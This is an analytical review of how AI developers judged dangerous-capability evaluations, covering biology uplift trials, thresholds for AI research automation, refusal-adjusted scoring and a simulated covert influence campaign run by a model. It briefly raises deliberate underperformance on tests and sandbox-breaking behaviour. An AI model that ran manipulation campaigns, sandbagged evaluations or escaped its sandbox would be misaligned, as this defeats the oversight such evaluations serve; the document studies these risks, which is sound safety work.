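Zhang and colleagues' trial can reveal few of the automated tests' errors, because it used the same questions and answer keys. If the Virology Capabilities Test covers knowledge that an attacker wouldn't need, a high score is misleading whether a model or a novice using a model achieves it. The trial adds evidence about whether people can use a model's knowledge, but it can't confirm that the tests cover the right knowledge. Researchers from SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, also worked on the trial.

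The laboratory trial avoids more of these errors:

| Possible error | Trial on test questions | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Shares it with the tests | Avoids it, because success depended on physical samples |
| Refusals | Reduces it, because people can rephrase or switch models | Reduces it further, with no safety classifiers and harmless tasks |
| Model recognises a test | May share it, because the questions are the same | Less likely, because the conversations resemble a student's ordinary questions |
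| Tests cover the wrong route to harm | Shares it | May share it, because the trial covers only one procedure |
| Model is out of date | Shares it if the tests used the same models | Shares it if the tests used the same models |

The shared view of how an attack would happen is the hardest of these to remove. Staff from SecureBio, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the laboratory trial, which probably improved it but may also have given it some of the automated tests' blind spots. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, and models might help with any of these.

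Trials also have their own sources of error. Participants know whether they have a model, which can affect their effort and confidence. Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly rate to most of the people answering written questions, with no reward for correct answers, so these participants may have tried less hard than a determined attacker would. In the laboratory trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the core tasks. Automated tests have none of these problems, so evaluators can still use each method to check the other.

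### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. The models available to participants changed during the trial, with GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last few weeks. In August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks". This is a developer's claim about its own model, and it doesn't show that novices could use the model to do laboratory work. But a trial of models from a year earlier can't rule out that novices could do so with the newer model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

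A positive result stays informative for longer than a negative one, because if a model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor with similar safeguards probably would too. A negative result becomes less informative with each new model. In an invented example, a trial lowers the chance that the current model gives novices substantial help from 30% to 10%, and each new generation has a 15% chance of doing so if no earlier one has. After three generations, the chance that at least one model gives substantial help is 45%, compared with 57% without the trial. After six, it is 66% compared with 74%. The trial's effect on the estimate shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and then to 8.

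Trials of written plans take less time, so developers can repeat them more often, but they leave out the physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model and others with only public tools. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some instructions from the group with the model received expert-level ratings, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

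Nobody in that trial did laboratory work, so a lack of manual skill can't explain why the other three fields showed no confirmed uplift. As in the laboratory trial, however, the lack of a confirmed effect doesn't prove there was none. Gupta and colleagues also asked one group to plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group revised without the model, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra time.

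An old trial can help a developer decide which automated tests to run on a new model. Hong and colleagues found that wrong DNA sequences and reagents held novices back in molecular cloning. A developer could give the old and new models the same cloning problems, using prompts like those the novices wrote. If the new model gives correct answers where the old one failed, the old cloning result is a poor guide to what novices could now do. If the new model makes the same mistakes, the result is still somewhat informative, at least for novices who rely on that model.

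## How Anthropic judged mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied on automated tests, ratings from a small number of experts and a planning exercise, and the results were mixed. It reported no new laboratory trial of the kind Hong and colleagues ran. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded from these results that Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, but hasn't reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

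Anthropic reached the CB-2 verdict by giving more weight to weaknesses that people noticed while working with the model than to its high scores on most of the automated tests. This reasoning can be sound only if the weaknesses would stop a capable team and also exist in the released model.

### The results

| Evaluation | Result | Mark for a notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
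| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the expert average |
| DNA screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method |
| RNA prediction and design | Passed the first mark | First: 75th percentile of 57 people. Second: the best person |
| Virus-shell prediction | Passed its only mark | Score of a standard protein model |
| Biology experts' ratings | Median of 2 out of 4 | None stated |
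| Chemistry experts' ratings | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one gave it 0 | None stated |
| Planning exercise | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialist from generalist teams | None stated |

The threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test is now too low to help with the verdict. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average, but so did two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 (0.59) and Claude Opus 5 (0.55). The test also can't rank these models reliably, because a software update reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which had scored 0.59 and 0.56 on the previous version.

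In the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had eight attempts, each with a million tokens and up to two hours of tool use. Its prediction score was above the 90th percentile of people who had done the task, and one attempt beat the best person. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model passed the second mark, which requires the average of its attempts to beat the best person.

The virus-shell task uses a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model estimates how likely each of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's shell is to assemble correctly. Without training data or other software, Mythos 5.1 did better than ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. No one has taken this test, so the result doesn't show how Mythos 5.1 compares with an expert.

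The experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them from 0 to 4, the same scale Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, and none gave it a 4. They described it as very strong at choosing scenarios and planning logistics, and as a reliable partner for reviewing the literature.

Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise with Anthropic. Each of the five teams paired a PhD biologist with a specialist in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of them on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

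Anthropic also asked some of its STEM fellows to try to design a new or enhanced biological agent. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory protocols and operational planning.

### Why the same suite led to two verdicts

Anthropic's stated confidence about CB-1 varies across the card. The executive summary says the model has CB-1 capabilities, while the discussion of the automated tests concludes only that it "may cross" the threshold. Another passage says it is difficult to be fully confident either way.

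The difference hardly matters in practice because Anthropic had already treated weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities and built safeguards for them. Applying the same safeguards to Mythos 5.1 was a small burden compared with the harm of missing a real capability. Anthropic says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

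The poor result on DNA screening did not change the CB-1 verdict. Anthropic says the automatic grader may reject approaches that could work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. A test with both faults provides little evidence in either direction, and Anthropic plans to stop using it.

For CB-2, Anthropic did not consider strong automated results enough. It again calls the RNA and virus-shell tasks necessary but insufficient indicators. It also calls automated tests in general "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching a verdict, because they are short and carefully designed to bring out particular abilities, so they may miss how a model performs in a long research project.

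A later result supports this caution. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, did better than Mythos 5.1 on the prediction part of an RNA test. Yet Anthropic judges Haiku 5.5 to be well below Mythos 5.1 in the abilities needed to develop new biological weapons, partly because Haiku 5.5 struggled to turn its predictions into new designs. If that judgement is right, a high prediction score can reflect a narrow skill.

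But a model can have a capability even if its high scores don't prove it. To rule out the capability despite those scores, Anthropic relied on four weaknesses that it calls "disqualifying": few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, unreliable use of the literature and poor technical calibration.

### Would the weaknesses stop a capable team?

The weaknesses are decisive only if they are bottlenecks that the team can't overcome with its own resources. This condition is hard to meet for CB-2, because the threshold concerns a well-resourced team.

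| Weakness | What testers saw | What the team could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Few original ideas | The model mostly recombined published work and kept returning to the same design | Supply the ideas itself, if it has the expertise |
| Poor strategic judgement | The model built on the user's assumptions, was too optimistic and missed how errors compound | Challenge its plans, which it readily revised |
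| Unreliable use of literature | The model occasionally misstated what real papers had found | Read the papers |
| Poor calibration | The model presented guesses as firm figures and ignored limits on space and staff | Check its figures and plans |

Misstated papers and unreliable figures seem more likely to slow a team down than to stop it, since trained scientists could catch many of the errors. Anthropic replies, in effect, that catching them takes expertise in the field, and its red teamers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more errors. A team without such a person might not know which claims to check.

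Original ideas and strategic judgement are more likely to be bottlenecks, because a team would recruit a world-leading specialist to provide them. The evidence on ideas is also the strongest. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools partly fixed the four weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. Asking the model again didn't help much because it tended to produce the same design, so repeated attempts were far from independent.

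The evidence on judgement is less consistent. Anthropic concludes that the model accepts a user's framing instead of challenging it, but the STEM fellows reported that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them tell good options from bad. The fellows also said they had to use their own expertise to ask useful questions, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic doesn't say how it reconciled the two findings.

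It also matters whether each weakness could stop a team on its own or only in combination with the others. Calling each one disqualifying suggests that any one is enough. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being a real bottleneck. If these chances are independent, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one is. If all four weaknesses are symptoms of the same problem, so that either all of them are bottlenecks or none is, the chance is still 70%. The last three could easily have a common cause, since a model that doesn't recognise the limits of its knowledge might misread papers, guess at figures and approve weak plans.

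The planning exercise comes closest to testing the CB-2 definition directly, and its result counts somewhat against the verdict. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees. The specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

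This result is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than it first appears. Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is their own estimate. The specialists weren't necessarily world-leading. The task was also to defend crops, and designing a weapon could depend on different knowledge.

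The exercise was also too small to establish that the two kinds of team were equal. Two specialist teams can be placed among three generalist teams in ten ways, so even if the specialists had taken the top two places, there was a one-in-ten chance of that happening by luck. Graders might well have reported that they "couldn't reliably distinguish" the two kinds of team even if specialists had a real advantage.

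### An earlier version behind the human evaluations

Anthropic is inconsistent about which version of the model it tested. It states in one part of the card that all the evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but in its detailed account it explains that participants in the human exercises generally used an earlier helpful-only version, because the final model's refusals would have lowered its results. Anthropic calls the earlier version representative, but suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in it.

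The automated CB-2 tests ran on the final model and produced strong results, while the human exercises, which produced the evidence of weakness, mostly used the earlier version. This could have biased the CB-2 verdict towards safety. Because the type of test and the model version changed together, the results alone can't show which caused the difference.

The expert red teaming, the fellows' work and the planning exercise also provide less independent support than three separate studies would. The people and tasks differed, but if the earlier version had unusually poor judgement, that would have affected all three. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the earlier version would have shown the disqualifying weaknesses even if the final model had CB-2 capabilities. Finding those weaknesses could then reduce the odds that the final model had the capabilities by at most a factor of 6.7, however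 many exercises were run with the earlier version. An initial estimate of 20% could fall no lower than 3.6%.

Biology experts who had evaluated both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or lower than Mythos 5, although Anthropic saw modest gains across its chemical and biological evaluations as a whole. This discrepancy adds to the concern. It could be due to a weaker test version, higher expectations among the experts, or the small number of ratings.

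Anthropic's main answer is that similar weaknesses are "readily observed" in the final model. This is important evidence, but the card gives no figures for how often the weaknesses occur or how severe they are. Anthropic accepts that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence, and says it is working to fix the problem in future tests. A useful check would be to have experts try both versions on harmless research problems and rate them without knowing which is which.

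Tests of AI research also provide some evidence that Mythos 5.1 has poor judgement. METR found that the model performed below expert level on the two tasks in its assessment that required the most judgement and open-ended reasoning. Anthropic's researchers reported that the model often stated guesses as facts and repeated actions that weren't working. These findings make it less likely that the poor judgement was specific to the biology exercises, but they don't show how severe the problem is in biology.

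### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hasn't reached CB-2. But they questioned how firmly the evidence supports that conclusion and whether the same approach would be adequate for a more capable model.

They objected first that the verdict depends too heavily on a few people's subjective judgements. They thought the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed chemistry. The number of experts matters because Anthropic's CB-2 rule for Mythos Preview depended on how many gave a 4. If a third of all qualified experts would give a model a 4, there would still be a 30% chance that a panel of three included none of them. With nine experts, the chance would fall to 2.6%.

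With only three panelists, disagreement is also hard to interpret. The chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 0 found it a very weak assistant, while the other two thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The low rating may mean that the model is unreliable, that it knows little about that chemist's speciality, or that the chemist didn't use it effectively. The two higher ratings deserve more attention than the average of all three when judging what a skilled user could achieve.

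The reviewers also suspected that the token budget for the RNA task was too small. They compared the price of a million tokens with a scientist's pay and estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic ran a second version of the task with two million tokens, a 24-hour limit on tool use and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its original scores were not the best it could achieve, but it's unclear how much the token budget mattered because Anthropic changed the budget and the information together.

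Testing the budget separately would be cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the next model in the series at $40 per million output tokens, so ten million would cost $400 at that rate. Still, a higher RNA score probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, because Anthropic treats success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for the capability. The objection would matter more if Anthropic had used a low score to rule the capability out.

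The most important objection is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological verdict, although METR assessed the model's AI research ability. Outsiders did contribute to the biology evidence, with Dyno Therapeutics grading the RNA task and Frontier Design Group working on the planning exercise. But an independent assessor would review all the evidence, including unpublished material, and judge whether it supports the verdict. Such a review would be especially useful here because the decisive evidence consists of judgements that readers of the card can't check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the successor before release, but not whether any of them reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 verdict for that model.

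Anthropic also doesn't say when the weaknesses would stop being disqualifying. It set numerical marks for the automated tests but not for original ideas or judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the successor hasn't reached CB-2 but asks what result would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, Anthropic could keep finding flaws in a model after they had stopped mattering to a capable team. It could set a mark in advance, such as how often generalists using the model produce plans that specialists can't improve.

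Anthropic later used largely the same reasoning for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) places that model below CB-2 because the model didn't improve on several of the disqualifying weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. Any mistake about Mythos 5.1 is therefore more serious, because it could carry over into the verdict on a later model.

Anthropic reduced the consequences of a possible mistake by giving Mythos 5.1 the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. These restrict access to research abilities that could be used for good or harm, and they go beyond the safeguards on weaker models such as Opus 5. The extra safeguards make a negative verdict easier to defend, although vetted organisations can still obtain a version with fewer biological restrictions.

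### Replacing saturated tests of AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress in the field. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

Recent Claude models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company no longer gives those tasks much weight and didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model, and they didn't consider it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its internal measures of progress, although it warns that these measures lag, so a very recent change would be hard to detect.

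Dropping saturated tasks is reasonable, but a small sample of them could still serve as a check on the set-up. If Mythos 5.1 had failed tasks that its predecessors completed easily, Anthropic would have had reason to look for a missing tool or deliberate underperformance.

CoBench, a newer Anthropic test, uses problems from the company's own work. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the known cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and treats Mythos 5.1's result as further evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace them.

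Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the score may be misleading because Mythos 5.1 tended to carry out shorter investigations with the same token budget. That is plausible, though Anthropic doesn't think the shorter investigations changed the score much. The verdict still depends heavily on staff impressions, which can also be wrong. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimated how much Mythos Preview had increased their productivity, which they put at about four times on average.

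METR's assessment supports the verdict on Mythos 5.1, but it isn't fully independent of Anthropic's evidence. METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR noted that its finding of weak judgement matched what the interviewee had said. The interview and the company's verdict may both be based on the same experience of using the model, so they shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

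METR ran its own tests over ten working days, giving Mythos 5.1 an open-ended research project, a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly. The model did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the training contest, where progress is easy to measure, but remained below expert level on the other two tasks. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also said that the contest result was consistent with an above-trend increase in some relevant abilities, while Anthropic's general capability index showed no further acceleration. These findings can both be true because a general index gives little weight to an improvement in one narrow skill.

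The verdict depends on a narrow margin if the pace of progress has nearly doubled. thezvi disputes Anthropic's later verdict on Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns a different internal model and a later date, so it doesn't show that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 was wrong. But if the uncertainty is that wide, an estimate just below 2 can't firmly rule out that the pace has doubled.

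### An inconclusive positive result on manipulation

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. The higher threshold, Tier 2, requires a model to run one from beginning to end with less than 10% human oversight. The model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

In the test, a helpful-only version of the model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. It has to create accounts, publish posts and adapt when the platforms ban it or limit its activity. Anthropic ran two scenarios, one meant to discourage people from voting and one meant to deepen social divisions. It reports the median score out of 32 from eight attempts at the highest difficulty:

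| Model | Discouraging voters | Deepening divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |

These scores place Mythos 5.1 in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but it classifies the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appears to be saturated. That alone is a weak reason to discount a positive result. Saturation makes it hard to tell how far a model exceeds the level a test can measure, but it doesn't show that the model falls short of that level. Saturation weakens the result only if models below the threshold could also score near 29.

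The other reason, that Claude models played the people whom the campaign targeted, is much stronger. The test couldn't establish whether a human would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief, and those effects are an essential part of the Tier 2 definition. A simulated person might also be unusually responsive to arguments written by a related model, which would raise the scores in both scenarios. The test is still good evidence that the model can organise a campaign in this simulated environment.

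"Inconclusive" is therefore a more accurate description than a negative verdict would have been. Anthropic handled its uncertainty about CB-1 differently, by treating the model as having the capability. For manipulation, it leaves the question open and says it will keep improving its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. A trial with people could test the missing part directly, but only if researchers could measure trust and lasting changes in belief without subjecting participants to a harmful campaign.

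## How other verdicts were reached, and what outsiders could check

Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5.1 had reached its lower biological threshold and argued that it hadn't reached the higher one. Other published verdicts divide in a similar way. A developer needs little evidence to add safeguards on the grounds that it can't rule a capability out, but it needs much more to explain why a model with high scores is still below a threshold.

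| Model | Subject | Verdict | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biology | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic couldn't rule out the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biology | High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI research | Below the threshold | Staff judgement, after benchmarks reached their marks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Biology | Below the threshold | Better plans, but still with ruinous errors |
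| GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) | Biology | High | Three of four tests above their marks |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Cyber, biology and stealth | May be approaching thresholds | A marked rise in capability |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Biology | High | Separate groups of tests for High and Critical |

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Claude Opus 4 went through uplift trials, expert red teaming, long virology tasks, knowledge questions, a DNA-screening task and several tests of laboratory and computational skills. Anthropic couldn't rule out from the results that the model would give the kind of help that calls for its stronger ASL-3 protections, so it applied them. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

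Under this rule, poor tests lead to more safeguards, whereas they would lead to fewer if the developer had to prove danger first.

Overlap between the tests matters more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. If Anthropic counted one strong signal several times for Opus 4, the worst outcome was some unnecessary protection. To clear Sonnet 4, Anthropic had to trust its weaker results, which a fault shared by the tests could have produced. If Opus 4, as a reference model, did well on the same set-up, that offers some reassurance that such a fault wasn't the cause.

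OpenAI applied a similar rule two months later to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT agent* system card says OpenAI activated its High safeguards despite having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how OpenAI defines High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cyber precautions for GPT-6 Astra as the same approach it had taken to biology in 2025.

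Both phrasings are compatible with a very wide range of probabilities. A developer that thinks there is a 3% chance of a capability can say that it can't rule the capability out and that it has no definitive evidence, and so can one that thinks the chance is 80%. A reader who wants to know whether the next model will cross the threshold would learn more from a rough probability, even with a wide margin of error.

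### When the benchmarks reached their marks

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5, its threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic had set marks on a group of benchmark tasks, and it could easily conclude that a model scoring below them had not reached the threshold. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" those marks, so to argue that the model was still below the threshold, the company also relied on a survey of its staff and on their impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks.

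None of the 18 people surveyed, all among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), believed it could fully automate such a job. Anthropic expected the model to struggle with investigating problems, communicating with colleagues and staying on course for several weeks.

Anthropic discounted the benchmarks because their tasks were short and well defined, unlike a junior researcher's job. This reason is sound but limited. Low scores could have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, but high scores weren't enough to show that it had. Anthropic adds that the model only just reached the benchmarks' marks. This is a weaker reason, because once a model reaches those marks, the benchmarks can no longer rule out that it has reached the threshold.

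The order in which a developer consults its evidence also affects the error rate. Suppose it surveys its staff only when the benchmarks are positive, and clears the model if the survey is negative. A capable model is then caught only if both methods detect it, as under the rule that every result must be positive. If the benchmarks detect 95% of capable models and the survey independently detects 70%, the sequence detects about 67%. A related problem arose with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's original reason for its verdict no longer applied, but it kept the verdict and changed the argument.

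Anthropic made less depend on this verdict. A model that crossed the threshold would need a written argument that its misaligned goals, if it had any, posed no unacceptable risk. Anthropic committed to writing one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so it would no longer have to decide borderline cases. It had not done a full analysis of this kind for Opus 4.5, but said it could make a case at least as strong as the one it had published for Opus 4.

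### What the staff survey could show

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the survey's decision rule. Anthropic would count the survey as negative if most respondents thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it sped up work less than threefold. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of respondents believed it could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

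An invented example supports him. Suppose 40% of heavy users would recognise the ability in a model that had it, and 5% would wrongly see it in a model that lacked it. If five of 18 respondents said yes, the likelihood ratio would be about 83, assuming they judged independently. A prior probability of 20% that the model had the ability would then rise to 95%. A majority rule would still clear the model, because 13 of the 18 said no.

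The objection counts against the rule more than the verdict, because none of the 18 respondents said the model had the ability. With the same invented rates, 18 independent denials would cut the odds that the model had it by a factor of about 3,900. These denials weren't independent, because the respondents all worked for the same company and used the model in Claude Code. Anthropic itself thought it plausible that a model with a highly effective scaffold might not be far from the threshold. If there is a 10% chance that a shared limitation would have hidden the ability from all 18, their answers can cut the odds by at most a factor of ten.

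Greenblatt suggested that respondents should have at least a week or two with the model before answering and that Anthropic should publish the exact questions. He also wanted a lower threshold and harder tasks that take a person a week or two. Harder tasks would do the most to reduce the dependence on opinion.

He still agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. His confidence came largely from the assumption that the model was a fairly continuous step from its predecessors, and from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. His agreement is therefore partly independent support for the conclusion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's published evidence was enough to reach it. The assumption of continuity is least reliable when a developer changes its training methods or greatly increases the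 scale of a model, changes that outsiders often can't see.

### Better plans that still failed

The biology verdict on Opus 4.5 relied heavily on one kind of result, from an uplift trial with experts. The model was meaningfully more helpful than earlier ones, and participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, but their protocols still contained critical errors that would have made them unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its higher threshold, CBRN-4, but called this "less clear" than it would like.

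CBRN-4 concerned whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of the best. Such a programme would employ people who could find and fix mistakes in a protocol. The remaining errors are therefore good evidence about what participants could produce in the trial but weaker evidence about whether the threshold was met, much like the correctable weaknesses in Mythos 5.1.

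Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the actors involved, the abilities they would need and how test results translate into risk, partly because some of the relevant information is restricted. This uncertainty affects every test in the suite. More virology questions wouldn't reduce it, and a second uplift trial would reduce it only if it were designed around better information about these actors' programmes.

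Anthropic also combined scores from several snapshots of the model cautiously. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomy tests, so it compiled every score that any of them achieved. This protects against testing only a weak snapshot, the concern that later arose with Mythos 5.1, but it also favours scores raised by chance. If six equally able snapshots have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be almost 4 points above their true ability on average.

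A profile compiled from the best scores of different snapshots may not describe any real model. If one snapshot can only design an experiment and another can only troubleshoot it, the profile suggests a model that can do both, though neither snapshot can. Overestimating ability in this way is reasonable when the developer wants to rule out danger, but the separate best scores aren't evidence that one model can do both.

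In its account of the decision, Anthropic lists automated tests, uplift trials, expert red teaming and outside assessments as its sources of evidence, but doesn't explain how far they share assumptions or causes of error. So an outsider can't tell how much each source added.

### A verdict that depended on how OpenAI counted refusals

OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only the boundary of what the model will answer and who can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports both models' results on a test of hazardous biological knowledge:

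| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct, with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Correct as a share of questions answered (approximate) | 89% | 86% |

The first two rows are OpenAI's figures, and the last is the second divided by the share of questions that the model didn't refuse. This adjusted figure is approximate because the score uses the most common answer from 32 attempts, and attempts may be counted differently in the refusal rate. Still, the adjustment almost eliminates the 15-point gap between the models. Since their weights are identical, refusals are by far the most likely explanation for the gap.

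OpenAI's threshold for High on this test is 80%, so neither raw score reaches it. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% on that basis. With this adjustment, the model exceeds the threshold for High on three of four tests, which is why OpenAI kept it at High.

At least one of the three positives therefore depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The adjustment is deliberately generous, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. Erring in that direction is right for ruling out a capability, but it makes the adjustment a poor way to compare two models, because the one that refuses more gains more from it.

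The count of three in four is also hard to interpret without knowing how the tests overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests, including questions about laboratory protocols, a troubleshooting benchmark and a set of virology troubleshooting questions. A model good at diagnosing failed experiments could do well on more than one of these. The overlap probably doesn't make the verdict less reliable here, because OpenAI had already placed the same weights at High, and a change in refusals gives no reason to think the underlying ability had fallen.

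With the release, OpenAI also lowered Astra's score on World Class Bio, a SecureBio test, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because SecureBio's original run had web search switched on while the comparison models had no search. The difference is small. Outsiders could hardly have made this correction themselves, because they would need the tool settings for every model to notice the error.

### GPT-6.2 and the tests without a threshold

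OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It sorts the biological evaluations into those that assess High capability, those that assess Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". OpenAI placed both models at High in biology and chemistry and at Critical in cybersecurity. It placed Astra at High in AI self-improvement and Sol below High.

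Unlike a long list of scores, the sorting shows readers which results OpenAI considered relevant to which threshold. It also means that a test with no threshold can show a large improvement without formally counting as a positive.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of three evaluations that it calls exploratory:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
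- In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures the accuracy of each method and grades its novelty separately.
- In a test by Sequitur Research, the model carries out weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. It designs the experiments, operates instruments and recovers from mistakes, with no further guidance once the run has started.

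"Exploratory" is a fair label for Bio-Probe because it uses only 21 results. They are unpublished, so the model can't answer from memory. If each result counted as one independent prediction, a measured accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The true uncertainty could be larger, because each academic supplied three results on average and those may come from related experiments.

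For EUREKA-Bench, the important figure is the share of methods that are both accurate and novel. If 40% of a model's methods were accurate and 40% were novel, the share that were both could be anything from zero to 40%, so an outsider couldn't work it out from the two separate scores.

Sequitur's test is harder to dismiss because it covers a long sequence of work that question-and-answer tests omit. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. The simulation also assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, so the result provides little evidence about what a novice could do in an ordinary room. It is more relevant to a Critical capability, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines in general terms as one that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm.

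### Conflicting evidence about the new model

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the card, reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose a little overall on the tests for Critical. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, while Sequitur found large improvements.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge at the start of a search. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

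This negative result is evidence about the kind of user the experts imitated, but much weaker evidence about a skilled team, which would ask better questions and supply its own ideas. The panel of two was also even smaller than the panel of three experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 in chemistry.

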